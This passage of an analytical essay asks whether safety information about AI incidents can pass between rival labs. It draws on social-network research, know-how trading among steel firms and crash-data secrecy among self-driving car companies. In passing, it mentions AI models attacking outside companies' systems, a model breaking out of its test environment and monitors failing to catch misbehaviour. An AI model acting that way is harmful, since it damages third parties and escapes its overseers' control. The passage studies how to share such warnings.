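Trust differs from the other barriers because it may explain why strong ties work at all. Levin and Cross (2004), in *The Strength of Weak Ties You Can Trust*, treated trust as separate from tie strength. They surveyed three companies and found strong support in each for a model in which trust mediates the link between strong ties and useful knowledge. In this model, two people with a strong tie tend to trust each other, and that trust helps one get useful knowledge from the other.

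If this is right, a lab can sometimes get the benefit without years of friendship, because trust can also come from a reputation for careful published work or from a former employer in common. An engineer might trust an acquaintance for these reasons and still have access to the unfamiliar news that weak ties provide. Rivals, however, need to trust each other. The receiver needs to believe that the source is competent and isn't exaggerating, and the source needs to believe that the receiver won't use the story to win a customer or pass it to a journalist. A strong technical reputation doesn't assure the source of that.

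People who answer a survey may remember an adviser as trustworthy because the advice was good, in which case the trust came after the useful knowledge. Levin and Cross found the same link between trust and useful knowledge in three companies, so it is unlikely to be chance, but this doesn't show which came first.

### Email at a recruiting firm

Aral and Van Alstyne studied actual email messages from an executive recruiting firm with 14 offices across the United States, whose staff matched candidates to clients' vacancies. For $100 each, 87% of the eligible employees allowed the use of their email, which yielded more than 125,000 messages from ten months between October 2002 and March 2004. Software disguised the content to protect privacy. The firm's accounts showed who worked on each project, how long each project took and how much revenue each recruiter brought in.

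To measure what an email was about, Aral and Van Alstyne turned it into a list of keyword counts. If the lists in someone's inbox differed widely from one another, that person's incoming information was diverse. They then calculated two more quantities for each recruiter and month:

*bandwidth = emails received ÷ number of contacts*

*total non-redundant information = emails received × diversity of their topics*

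In an average month, a recruiter exchanged email with about 17 contacts and received about 80 messages. As a recruiter's network became more diverse, meaning that the contacts had fewer links with one another, each tie carried less. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a 21% fall in bandwidth. Aral and Van Alstyne compared different months for the same recruiter, so lasting traits such as sociability cannot explain the result.

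Limited time only partly explains why ties in scattered networks carry fewer messages. Recruiters with more contacts exchanged more messages with each one, up to roughly the average network size, beyond which bandwidth began to fall. Aral and Van Alstyne concluded that the nature of the relationships in a scattered network also keeps volume down.

Diversity and bandwidth were both associated with more new information, but to very different degrees. The table shows how many standard deviations new information changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity or bandwidth.

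| Increase in | Diversity of incoming topics | Total non-redundant information |
|---|---|---|
| Network diversity | about 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Bandwidth | 0.085 | 0.35 |

Much of frequent contact's apparent advantage in the right-hand column, where its effect is five times as large, follows from how the measure is built. Total non-redundant information is the number of emails multiplied by their diversity. If every contact sent each message twice, the diversity of the inbox would stay the same and the total would double, even though the extra emails contained nothing new. In the firm's data, the total had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of emails received, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bandwidth is also a count of emails, divided by contacts, so the finding shows little more than that people who get more email per contact get more email.

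The diversity column is better evidence because that measure does not directly include the number of messages. In that column, network structure mattered somewhat more than bandwidth, although bandwidth still had a positive effect. The 21% fall also holds despite the objection. Together, these results support a trade-off between varied and frequent contacts, but they do not show that frequent contacts deliver more news that the receiver did not already have.

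The same difficulty affects the test of the three conditions under which bandwidth should matter most. As predicted, bandwidth mattered more when contacts' information changed quickly or covered many topics, and network diversity mattered less when contacts' information overlapped. These effects appeared for the total but were not significant for diversity. The measures of all three conditions also gave more weight to contacts who sent more messages, so they rose with email volume. The conditions still make sense in theory, but the recruiting firm's data support them less than the published conclusions suggest.

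Recruiters who received more non-redundant information brought in more revenue. Each additional standard deviation of it was associated with about $2,900 more revenue per person per month, compared with an average of about $21,000. Above the average amount of information, however, more information was associated with lower revenue. Aral and Van Alstyne thought that further news either no longer affected these recruiters' decisions or exceeded what they could process. A safety team that subscribed to every available feed of indicators might also receive more than it could process. Aral and Van Alstyne made no causal claim about revenue, because the best recruiters may simply attract more information.

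### News and discussion

*Productivity Effects of Information Diffusion in Networks*, a 2007 draft by Aral, Brynjolfsson and Van Alstyne, used the same ten months of email to compare how two kinds of content spread through the firm, which a count of emails can't show. It followed several thousand examples of each. Event news was simple, factual and of interest to many people, such as word of coming layoffs at a company where recruiters might find candidates. Discussion topics were more specific and interested only a few people, such as an exchange between recruiters about whether a candidate suited a particular job.

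News caused a burst of messages and spread quickly through most of the firm. Neither the strength of the tie between two people nor a history of working together affected whether news passed between them. Discussion topics did not spread far, and were more likely to move along stronger ties, between people who had shared projects, and up or down the hierarchy. The researchers measured tie strength by the volume of email between two people, so "stronger" here means higher bandwidth, not necessarily closer friendship.

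This is the closest match in the email studies to the difference between an alert and a diagnosis. An alert about an AI incident resembles event news because it is short and every safety team wants it. Working out why a model kept attacking a real company's systems resembles a discussion topic, with a few specialists asking each other questions. The draft suggests that a lab could get the alert from almost anyone but would need a busier tie for the diagnosis.

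Part of this result may be circular, however, because Aral and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of content by how people used them. A subject that produces a lot of back-and-forth will turn up between people who exchange a lot of email. The finding about news is less affected, because a sudden burst of messages could in principle have travelled only along strong ties.

Tie strength did not matter in that finding, so it does not favour weak ties either. Granovetter's footnote about the rumour predicts this result for a population where nobody loses interest in repeating it. In a firm of this size, useful news could reach nearly everyone by some route. Aral and colleagues still found that productivity fell when news was delayed, and that each new word a recruiter saw beyond the average was associated with roughly $70 of extra revenue.

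### Three kinds of new information

Aral and Dhillon, who studied a year of email at a medium-sized digital media firm, thought earlier research had been vague about what counts as new. They gave the example of two messages, one containing two unfamiliar facts that are close to what the reader already knows, and the other containing a single fact unlike anything the reader has seen. The first message has more new facts, but many people would call the second more novel.

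They therefore separated three qualities. Diversity is the range of topics, non-redundancy is the amount of unrepeated material, and uniqueness is how far one contact's information differs from what all the other contacts send. They measured each quality for individual ties, whereas the recruiting study had relied on averages across a person's whole network. In the published version, *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?* (2022), strong ties in close-knit groups delivered more diversity and more non-redundant information, while weak bridging ties delivered the most unique information.

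The distinction helps with a problem in the earlier toy calculation, which counted every new item equally. A lab most wants an acquaintance to send the one warning that no other contact would have sent, which is a matter of uniqueness. It wants an investigator at the rival lab to provide a wide range of connected details, which is closer to diversity and volume. Aral and Dhillon's result suggests that people get these things from different ties. But uniqueness measures distance between topics, not importance, so an acquaintance who wrote only about sailing would score very highly.

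The published study found that people with diverse networks accumulated more new information over the months, and interpreted this to mean that weak bridging ties contribute most in the long run. The working paper added that people who kept the same contacts from month to month received more new information than those whose contacts kept changing, even though new people might be expected to bring new subjects. If the same is true between labs, a safety team would benefit more from keeping in touch with a fixed set of acquaintances than from making new ones at every conference.

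### The LinkedIn experiment

It is hard to separate cause from effect in all of these studies. In research on jobs, for example, people who want to move make new contacts for that reason, and ambitious people may have both more contacts and more offers. Wang and Uzzi (2022) wrote in *Science* that no one had causally tested the theory of weak ties before the LinkedIn experiment, which appeared in the same issue.

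The experiment used People You May Know, the feature that suggests new connections to LinkedIn members. LinkedIn had tested different versions of it on randomly chosen members. Some versions led people to form more weak ties, while others led to more strong ties or changed the total number of ties. Researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT later analysed the results. The first wave, in 2015, involved over 4 million people and 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, involved more than 16 million people around the world, who formed about 2 billion new connections, made more than 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs.

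The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages between two members after they had connected. The other was the overlap between their networks before they connected:

*overlap = M ÷ (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)*

Here M is the number of connections the two people share, and D₁ and D₂ are their total connections. If one member has 300 connections, the other has 310 and they share 10, the overlap is 10 ÷ 598, or about 1.7%. This measure is very close to the share of combined contacts in Granovetter's premise.

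The researchers measured an outcome they called a job transmission. They recorded one when a member joined a company where a connection had already worked for at least a year, if the two had also been connected for at least a year. They did not check whether the connection had mentioned the job, though shared information is a likely explanation for the pattern.

An ordinary correlation in the data suggested that strong ties were more useful, as large studies of Facebook had also found. The result reversed when the researchers used only the changes in each person's contacts that came from the random assignment. A new tie became more likely to lead to a job as the number of mutual connections rose to about ten, and less likely beyond that, so moderately weak ties worked best by this measure. When tie strength was measured by number of messages, the weakest ties were the most useful and the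 strongest the least, with little difference in the middle.

The two measures gave differently shaped curves, which supports Neal's advice, given after testing Granovetter's assumptions, to measure the strength of a tie separately from whether it is a bridge. Mutual connections are a better indicator of bridging, and messages are a better indicator of strength. A person with no mutual connections may have the most unfamiliar information but little reason to help, while someone with a few mutual connections is easier to vouch for. That would fit Levin and Cross's account of trust, although the experiment did not measure trust.

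The figure of ten mutual connections doesn't carry over to AI labs. LinkedIn members in the 2019 wave had several hundred connections on average, and many of those ties probably involve no contact in a given year. In a field as small as frontier AI safety, two people who have never spoken might easily have more than ten acquaintances in common.

The effect also varied between industries. In industries that rely heavily on information technology and software, adding weak ties led to more job applications than adding strong ones. The same was true of industries with more robots, more scope for remote work and more tasks suited to machine learning. The reverse was true in industries with less software and fewer robots. The classification was based on the skills and occupations that industries hire for, so this is not a result about AI companies. The comparison used applications made within three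 months because the 2019 wave was too recent for the researchers to track job moves.

The experiment had other limits. Members could ignore the suggestions, and those who saw them were slightly younger and more active in looking for work. The number of messages was known only after two people had connected, so the experiment controlled it less directly than the overlap in their contacts. Every tie in the analysis was also new, so a "strong" tie could be a week-old connection between two people with many mutual contacts, which is very different from the relationship between two engineers who have worked together for years.

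The experiment's most important limit for this question is that it measured job outcomes. A job lead is a small piece of codified information that needs to arrive only once, and the receiver needs little help to understand it. Diagnosing a technical failure may take many exchanges, and someone who understands half of a diagnosis may apply the wrong fix. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weak ties can put people in touch with opportunities they would otherwise have missed, and some evidence by analogy about alerts. It provides almost no evidence about whether an acquaintance could explain why a monitor failed to detect a model attacking the wrong target.

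### Where the two designs agree

In both the observational studies and the experiment, simple information could pass well without a strong tie. Hansen's teams worked faster with weak ties when the knowledge was codified, the recruiters' news spread regardless of tie strength, and LinkedIn members gained more job moves from weaker ties than from the strongest. Only the first and third results favour weak ties, but none suggests that a lab needs close friends at its rivals to hear simple news.

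In both studies, the best tie also depended on the circumstances, so weaker ties were not always better. Hansen's result reversed as the knowledge became more complex, and the LinkedIn result changed with the number of mutual connections and the industry.

The evidence that complex knowledge needs strong or frequent ties is weaker because it comes from observational studies. In the LinkedIn data, strong ties looked better until the researchers used the random assignment. The email studies could have a similar problem. A shared project could lead two recruiters both to email each other often and to discuss its candidates, even if the tie itself had no effect. Testing the claim properly would mean randomly assigning engineers to frequent or occasional contact with someone who understood a difficult fault, and then checking which of them could fix it.

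The claim is still plausible, because people who don't understand an explanation need to ask questions. Hansen also measured the speed of real projects, which is harder to explain away than a pattern in email traffic. A lab could reasonably act on the claim, though with less confidence than in the finding about simple news.

### From colleagues to rivals

In the workplace studies, the engineers, recruiters and media staff learned from people who had the same employer and so had a motive to help them. That motive may be missing between rival labs, where an engineer who explains a monitor to a competitor may even help it release its next model sooner. This difference is likely to affect explanations more than alerts, because an alert takes a few minutes to send.

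Colleagues also share a vocabulary. Everyone at the recruiting firm knew what its eight project categories meant. Safety researchers at different labs share much of their technical language, but each lab has its own names for internal tools, its own severity scores and its own idea of what counts as an incident. In their first conversations, they would have to check whether they were talking about the same thing. A diagnosis that took 12 exchanges inside one company might take more between two, which would make occasional contact even less adequate than Hansen's results suggest, at least until the two sides had worked together a few times.

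The largest difference may be whether people have permission to talk. A recruiter who heard about layoffs could forward the news to anyone in the firm without asking a manager, which probably helps explain why the news spread regardless of the strength of ties. An engineer at an AI lab would need to trust a competitor's employee a good deal to risk mentioning an unpublished incident, even in one sentence. So the finding that simple news needs no strong tie is among the least likely to hold between rival labs before an incident is public, when the sensitivity of the information could matter more than its complexity.

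The LinkedIn experiment does not clearly escape this objection, even though most job moves are between employers and the information therefore crosses a company boundary. An employee who tells an outsider about a vacancy is normally doing the employer a favour. Few employers would say the same of an employee who told a competitor that the company's model had broken out of its test environment.

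## Surveys and interviews on engineers at rival firms

Engineers at competing companies often help one another with technical problems, without a contract and sometimes without telling a manager. Eric von Hippel, who studied innovation at MIT, called this know-how trading, in which the engineer who helps expects a favour in return. He published a study of it among American steel producers in 1987. Stephan Schrader then surveyed the same industry, and Isabelle Bouty interviewed researchers in several others. Because the people they studied worked for different employers, their position was closer to that of staff at rival AI labs than to that of colleagues inside one company.

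### What steel producers traded

*Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes interviews, mostly by telephone, with plant managers and other manufacturing managers at 11 minimill firms, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. From a list of American producers, von Hippel chose the four with the largest capacity and six more at random. He added the eleventh, Quanex, because some interviewees had described it as an exception.

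Managers at all ten of the other firms reported routinely trading proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Typically, an engineer with a problem would telephone someone they had met at a conference. That person would judge whether the answer was vital to their own firm. If it was useful but not vital, and the caller seemed knowledgeable enough to return the favour later, they would help or suggest someone else who could. Some firms trained competitors' workers free of charge or sent staff to a rival's plant to help set up unfamiliar equipment. This help takes far more contact than a telephone call, so rivals sometimes passed on complex knowledge as well as tips.

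They held back what gave them a real advantage. One firm that was otherwise open kept a small innovation in rolling steel secret for several years. It let the firm roll a shape that some customers wanted and no other minimill could make, which earned the firm an extra $140 a ton. For comparison, a ton of ordinary wire rod cost about $284 to make in 1981. The firm apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which made its sales department furious.

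Top managers set general guidelines and left the decisions to their engineers, who tried to keep a rough balance over many exchanges. Nobody counted favours or insisted that they be returned immediately, but interviewees at both Bayou Steel and Chaparral told von Hippel that an exchange "must be reciprocal". Chaparral admitted visitors only from firms that would admit its staff in return.

Quanex told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, which some of the other interviewees disputed. It said its real competitors were specialty steel makers, who were normally secretive. In pilot interviews in other industries, von Hippel and his students found that know-how trading seemed common among aerospace firms but rare or absent among fabricators of powdered metal. In some industries, engineers traded half in secret. We therefore can't predict what AI labs will do from the steel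 firms' openness unless we know why industries differ.

### When helping a rival pays

Von Hippel's explanation starts with two quantities. *R* is the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how when its trading partner also has it, and *ΔR* is the extra profit the firm makes when the partner doesn't. Suppose two firms each know one thing the other doesn't, and both things are equally valuable. The table gives one firm's profit in each case, with invented numbers in the last column.

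| What happens | Profit | If R = 10 and ΔR = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm gets help and gives none | 2R + ΔR | 23 |
| Both firms help | 2R | 20 |
| Neither firm helps | R + ΔR | 13 |
| The firm gives help and gets none | R | 10 |

In a single exchange, the firm makes more by refusing to help, whatever its partner does. It makes 23 instead of 20 if the partner helps, and 13 instead of 10 if the partner doesn't. But if both refuse, each makes 13 when it could have made 20, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual help beats mutual secrecy when 2R is greater than R + ΔR, or R is greater than ΔR. If ΔR were 14, each firm would make 24 if both kept quiet and only 20 if both traded, so they should not trade however often they meet.

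Repetition matters because the partner can stop helping. With the numbers in the table, a firm that refuses once gains 3, but if its partner then refuses for good, the firm loses 7 in every later exchange. A standard calculation for repeated games, which von Hippel did not include, shows that a firm does at least as well by helping if the chance of another exchange is always at least ΔR ÷ R, or 30% here. The two engineers therefore need to expect to deal with each other again, but they don't have to be close. Acquaintances who meet at the same conference every year may have that expectation, though two strangers sharing a taxi probably won't.

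According to von Hippel, ΔR is usually small because most proprietary know-how is not vital and a competent firm could work it out with some time and money. In his example, an aerospace engineer was having trouble making a part precisely enough from a new composite material. A colleague at a rival firm told him what that firm had learned about mould design and processing temperatures. Without this help, the engineer's firm would have kept scrapping many parts until it found its own solution.

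ΔR can rise sharply when a rival has no time to work something out for itself. Aerospace engineers said that they stopped trading relevant information before a competition for an important government contract and resumed after the award. *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986) reports the same habit among oil company geologists, who stopped exchanging data on a piece of land a few weeks before bidding for leases on it. If AI labs behave similarly, their staff may talk to rivals least in the weeks before a major release, which could also be when hurried testing makes a warning most useful.

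The 1986 paper adds that a firm with more know-how than its partner has less reason to trade. If one firm has 20 pieces of knowledge, its rival has 10, and they exchange five each, they end up with 25 and 15, so the leader's relative advantage shrinks. In the pilot research, large innovative companies such as IBM and Kraft appeared to discourage trading more than smaller producers did. The best steel firms, however, chose partners as good as themselves. If AI labs followed the steel firms' pattern, the leading labs might exchange a good deal with one another and very little with a small developer that uses the same software.

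### How managers answered a competitor's request

Schrader's working paper *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990), which preceded a 1991 journal article, tested whether employees trade information in their firms' interest. Schrader sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at American specialty steel and minimill companies and got 294 usable replies. In the previous year, 85% of these managers had received a request for technical information from someone at another steel firm, and only 2% of those asked had never provided any. When rating sources of technical information, the managers on average scored colleagues at other firms at least as high as vendors, customers, journals and conference talks. Only colleagues at their own firm scored significantly higher.

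Schrader asked half of the managers to describe the last request they had granted, and the other half to describe the last one they had refused. This let him compare specific decisions instead of relying on managers' general accounts of how they behave. He received descriptions of 119 granted requests and 85 refusals. Another 43 managers who were asked to describe a refusal said they had not made one. Because he had asked for both kinds, the proportion can't be used to infer how often managers refuse. He then used a statistical model to estimate which circumstances distinguished the granted requests from the refused ones.

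| Circumstance | Chance that the manager helped |
|---|---|
| Helping would make the other person more willing to help later | Higher; the strongest effect |
| The other person and their firm had good technical knowledge | Higher |
| The other person could easily get the information elsewhere | Higher |
| The information concerned something the firms hardly competed on | Higher, but significant in only one version of the analysis |
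| The two firms competed directly | Lower |
| The information was important to the manager's own firm | Lower |
| The information was important to the person asking | No significant direct effect |
| The two people were friends with a history of exchanges | No significant effect |

These results fit von Hippel's argument well. Managers were less willing to help when ΔR was likely to be large, and more willing when they could expect something back. Competition did not rule out help. In about 29% of the granted requests, the two firms sold similar products to the same customers and were probably direct competitors. Schrader had to infer whether firms competed because managers in the pilot test disliked being asked directly.

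The steel firms hardly competed on complying with environmental and safety regulations, maintenance, or simplifying production. Managers seemed more willing to give help in these areas, although the effect was statistically significant only when Schrader filled in missing answers with estimates. AI labs compete partly on how safe and reliable their models are, so helping a rival with safety may hurt them more than it would have hurt the steel firms.

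Discouragingly, a rival's urgent need did not by itself make a manager more likely to help. Urgency may have had an indirect effect, because managers who had given information they thought was important to the other side expected more gratitude. About 70% of them chose one of the top two points on the seven-point scale for future help, compared with 48% of those who had given less important information.

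Schrader found no effect for friendship, but his data covered only actual requests. He suggests that friendship may determine who asks, since it is less embarrassing to ask a friend. The data cannot show how many engineers had a question for a competitor but never asked because they knew nobody there well enough. An AI lab that finds a fault in its own tests must admit to it when asking a rival whether it has seen the same thing. A friendly contact could matter a great deal for this first step, even if the rival's answer then depends on how sensitive the information is.

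Two customs in the steel industry made helping less risky. People were not supposed to pass on what they learned from another firm to a third, but they could say who had the information. News of uncooperative behaviour also travelled quickly, so anyone who took help without returning it could lose several contacts at once. Both customs depend on people knowing one another's reputations, which is plausible in a field as small as frontier AI safety. Such habits can also vary between countries. *Informal Cooperation in the US and Germany* (Sattler and Schrader, 1998) compared 438 managers at steel companies and found that the Germans were in contact with colleagues at other firms more often than the Americans were.

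Managers who rated their firm's participation in information trading higher also tended to rate its financial success higher, though the correlation was weak (0.19). Schrader thought trading could contribute to financial success, but successful firms are also more attractive to trade with.

### What researchers gave to trusted contacts

Bouty (1998), in *Gérez le paradoxe de vos laboratoires*, thought von Hippel and Schrader had oversimplified these decisions. An engineer may not know what is in the firm's interest, since giving away something valuable today can bring back something more valuable later. Engineers also have friends and ambitions of their own. Bouty interviewed 38 industrial researchers at 13 firms in six industries and collected 118 stories about exchanges with people outside the firm.

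She describes the decision as a series of filters. Researchers first rule out whatever they consider confidential, no matter who is asking. Employment contracts are too general to settle what counts as confidential, and some contracts treat everything that way, so researchers use their own judgement. Several interviewees pointed out that some officially secret information was known to everyone in the industry.

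Researchers also avoid subjects they are not responsible for, because they can't tell what is safe to say. Beginners are more cautious about this. One young researcher said it was not their place to tell outsiders anything and that people in a company never help out. An older colleague in the same laboratory had let researchers from another firm run experiments there without asking for anything immediate in return.

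Researchers still don't share what passes these filters with everyone. The better two researchers know each other, and the less their firms compete, the more they are prepared to exchange. They tend to barter with people they know less well, offering mostly ordinary scientific and technical information so that they won't lose much if they get nothing in return. One interviewee highlighted the names of people worth approaching before going to a conference. A technical chat with some foreign competitors revealed that they did not plan to market a new product themselves, because customers wanted to buy licences for it.

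Close contacts helped when asked, without bartering in this way, and trusted the other person to do the same. In one story, a researcher could have a sample examined for free because a friend had a better electron microscope. Researchers also gave close contacts drafts of unpublished papers and news about current projects. Bouty's later article, *Interpersonal and Interaction Influences on Informal Resource Exchanges Between R&D Researchers* (2000), concludes that people can exchange strategic resources only if they know and trust each other.

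These examples give more reason to doubt that simple news can pass between rivals without a strong tie. News about a current project can fit into one sentence, yet the researchers Bouty studied shared it only with people they trusted. The microscope work was easy to ask for, but it took up a friend's time. Both exchanges required a close tie because they involved risk or effort for the giver.

The evidence on trust warrants caution for two reasons. In Bouty's most striking story, a researcher's employer abruptly ended a joint project with a friend's company, and the researcher privately explained the reasons to the friend, including some of the information behind them. But the friend's company was not a competitor, so the story doesn't show that trust would have the same effect between direct rivals. The claim that researchers never share what they consider confidential is also hard to disprove,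 because someone who has shared something can always say they did not consider it confidential.

Schrader examined whether friendship made a manager more likely to grant a particular request, while Bouty looked at what kinds of things people would give to whom. Their findings on friendship may seem to conflict, but they asked different questions and may both be right about the exchanges they studied. In a survey of nanotechnology researchers, *Exchanging information through social links* separated trust, friendship and reciprocity across 594 relationships. Trust was essential when university researchers exchanged new information with one another, whereas friendship and reciprocity characterised their exchanges with companies and government bodies, a difference that would be hidden by calling all of these relationships "strong ties".

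Bouty's interviews also suggest that when a company forbids such contact, researchers who think an exchange is acceptable will carry on more discreetly and stop telling their colleagues what they learn. That silence would be especially harmful for safety information. An employee who hears privately that a rival's model got out of a test environment, but cannot admit to knowing it, may have trouble persuading anyone to check their own lab's tests. Treating everything as confidential also leaves staff with no basis for judging what they can share. Bouty recommends that firms explain clearly what is sensitive and why, and that experienced researchers guide newer ones.

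### Knowledge that moves with employees

An engineer who moves to a competitor can spend months passing on knowledge that would take many telephone calls to explain. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) looks for signs of this in the semiconductor industry using patent citations, which leave a partial record of who built on whose ideas. Almeida and Kogut found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. They also followed patent holders from firm to firm and found that these moves influenced how knowledge spread locally.

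Patents are public, so patent citations are better evidence about disclosed inventions than about secrets. They also leave out skills that nobody patents, such as knowing which monitor warnings to ignore. Even so, the study makes it plausible that hiring carries knowledge between firms. A new employee is well placed to pass on complex knowledge because they can look at the new employer's systems, answer questions as they come up and notice when someone has misunderstood.

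This route is of little use for urgent warnings, because people change jobs for their own reasons and on their own schedule. Someone who left a lab in June would know nothing first-hand about an incident there in July, though they may still know whom to ask.

### Closed groups and managed trading

Know-how trading can extend beyond private favours between two people, and von Hippel points out that firms can form a sort of club and trade only within it. Cybersecurity has several long-standing groups of this kind. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams links the teams that deal with attacks on their organisations, and sector information-sharing centres do similar work for industries such as banking and electricity. Members often label a message to show how far the recipient may pass it on, an explicit version of the steel industry's unwritten custom.

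Sharing with a group changes the incentives. When an engineer helps one caller, that caller owes them a favour. If the engineer posts a warning to 50 member companies, the recipients may feel no particular obligation, and members who never post can read as much as those who do. Von Hippel's 1986 paper suggests that the extra profit from keeping something secret falls gradually as more competitors learn it, so the contributor also gives up more by telling the whole group than by telling one trusted contact.

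The payoff argument predicts that members will be most willing to post information with almost no competitive value, such as the address of a malicious server, and will keep detailed diagnoses for people they know. Membership figures cannot confirm this, because a company may join only to listen. Message counts cannot either, because most of the messages could be automated lists. Better evidence would be how many members contribute, how soon after an incident they do so, and how often another member can act on what they send.

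*"Managed" Informal Information Trading* (von Hippel and Schrader, 1996) describes the oil scout system, through which oil exploration companies trade information under some supervision. The arrangement falls between private favours and a formal group. Many managers hesitate to allow know-how trading because they fear losses from exchanges that nobody oversees or documents. A lab with the same worry could authorise a few safety staff to talk to their counterparts at other labs and record what they disclose. These staff would get to know one another, although their colleagues might lose some of the chance contacts that bring unexpected news.

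### Why self-driving car companies hold back crash data

Steel engineers traded mostly production know-how. The self-driving car industry, where companies keep records of crashes and near-crashes, is a closer comparison for safety information about machine learning. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve industry employees who work with these records. The companies rarely share them with outsiders beyond what the law requires, even though tools for sharing already exist.

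The interviews revealed two main obstacles to sharing crash data. The first is that the data contain knowledge about the machine learning models and infrastructure that a company uses to make its cars safer. Preparing the data also takes a lot of work and expertise, and even sharing them within a company can cause political trouble. The second is that the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that helps their companies compete, rather than as public knowledge. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that companies keep the data secret more because they lack an incentive to share than because of practical difficulties.

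Mandatory reports have not made up for this. Official crash data often gives general facts, such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. Even the most comprehensive public datasets leave out details such as the car's exact movements and its speed when it crashed. An engineer at another company could learn from this data that a crash had happened, but would struggle to tell whether their own cars might fail in the same way.

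Twelve interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are across the industry. The interviewees also worked with the data day to day, so their employers' executives and lawyers may have had other reasons for refusing to share. Still, the study shows that engineers themselves can see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. By contrast, in Schrader's survey of the steel industry, safety was among the matters on which firms competed least.

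### One incident, two incentives

Von Hippel allows that firms can gain by giving safety information away. He mentions chemical companies that shared what they knew about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic by-product of some chemical processes. In his terms, keeping such knowledge to oneself has a negative value. If R is still 10 but ΔR is −3, a firm whose partner shares makes 20 by sharing and 17 by keeping quiet. If the partner doesn't share, the firm makes 10 by sharing and 7 by keeping quiet. Sharing is better in both cases, so the firm has reason to share even without a favour in return or a lasting relationship.

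A lab could have a selfish reason to warn a rival about an AI incident if a repeat would damage every lab. Suppose a second lab's model breaks into an outside company the same way the first lab's did. Customers may lose confidence in AI agents in general, and governments may restrict all the labs. The incentive is weaker if the public blames only the company involved, because the first lab might win some of its rival's customers. Whether the damage spreads probably depends on the incident, and a lab deciding whether to send a warning may have to guess.

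The records that explain an incident can have a positive ΔR even when the warning has a negative one. A large set of transcripts might show a competitor how a lab trains its agents, which tools it gives them and what its monitors look for. Like the records of near-crashes, it might also help a competitor train a better model. A lab can sometimes release such material, as Anthropic did when it published the transcript from its PyPI incident, but one selected transcript reveals much less than the millions that Anthropic searched.

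The more complex parts of an incident are often also the more sensitive ones, so it is hard to tell whether sharing them requires a closer relationship because of their complexity or their sensitivity. Frequent conversations help with complexity, but if the difficulty is sensitivity, a lab would do better to reveal less in its explanation. Sandhaus and colleagues propose that car companies share a virtual platform that recreates dangerous road situations, so they can exchange these situations without exposing the models that handle them. AI labs could similarly exchange test cases, although a rival whose model failed one might still need the first lab's help to understand why.

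## Informal contact between AI labs

Staff at rival labs change employers, write papers together, read the same forums and sign the same letters. These activities leave public traces, so it is fairly easy to show that people at different labs know one another. Cases in which one lab learned about an incident at another through such contact are much harder to find. The table grades the evidence that these contacts exist and that labs learn about incidents through them.

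| Route | Evidence of contact | Evidence that it carries incident information |
|---|---|---|
| Changing employer | Press reports | Inference |
| Writing papers together | First-hand: author lists | Inference |
| Training programmes, conferences, social circles | First-hand accounts, mostly anonymous | Inference |
| Public forums | First-hand: the posts themselves | First-hand |
| Evaluators and contractors | First-hand: reviews and joint papers | First-hand as far as the evaluator, inference beyond |
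| Joint letters | Inference from the signatures | Inference |

### People who change employer

Anthropic has drawn many people from its rivals. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives was about to leave, after several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic.

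People who move to a rival lab usually keep friends at the old one. Such a friendship starts as a strong tie, and it can also be a bridge if nobody else connects the two teams, though Granovetter's derivation implies that strong ties are unlikely to be bridges. When many people move between the same two labs, each friendship matters less as a bridge, but together they form what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have one. The friends could pass on an alert or the name of a faulty supplier in a sentence, and might be able to share a diagnosis if they still talk often and are willing to take the risk.

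Friends at rival labs can warn each other, but people who change jobs mostly take their skills to Anthropic, which few seem to leave. According to Zeki figures published in Fortune (2026), Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to about 2 to 1 by summer 2026. The figures do not show where the leavers went. Still, skill at detecting incidents is probably the kind of knowledge that employees can most easily take with them, and if Anthropic's staff have developed it, few of them are taking it to a rival.

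### Co-authors

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a monitor can search it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described this monitoring as an opportunity for AI safety that labs could easily lose. Of the paper's 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, universities, evaluation organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

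The 22 authors from the three largest labs form 151 cross-lab pairs. Most of these pairs may never have discussed the paper, because each author could have sent comments only to the two joint first authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Neither worked at a lab at the time; Korbak was at the UK institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. Three other authors, one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, share a symbol in the author list and may have worked together more closely.

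The paper is evidence of at most a weak tie between most of its authors. A small core may have had high-bandwidth ties while writing it, though only on one narrow subject. Afterwards, any of the authors could plausibly send a co-author at another lab an alert, or ask whether that lab had seen a particular fault. Sharing a full diagnosis seems likely only within the core, and only for a fault related to models' reasoning.

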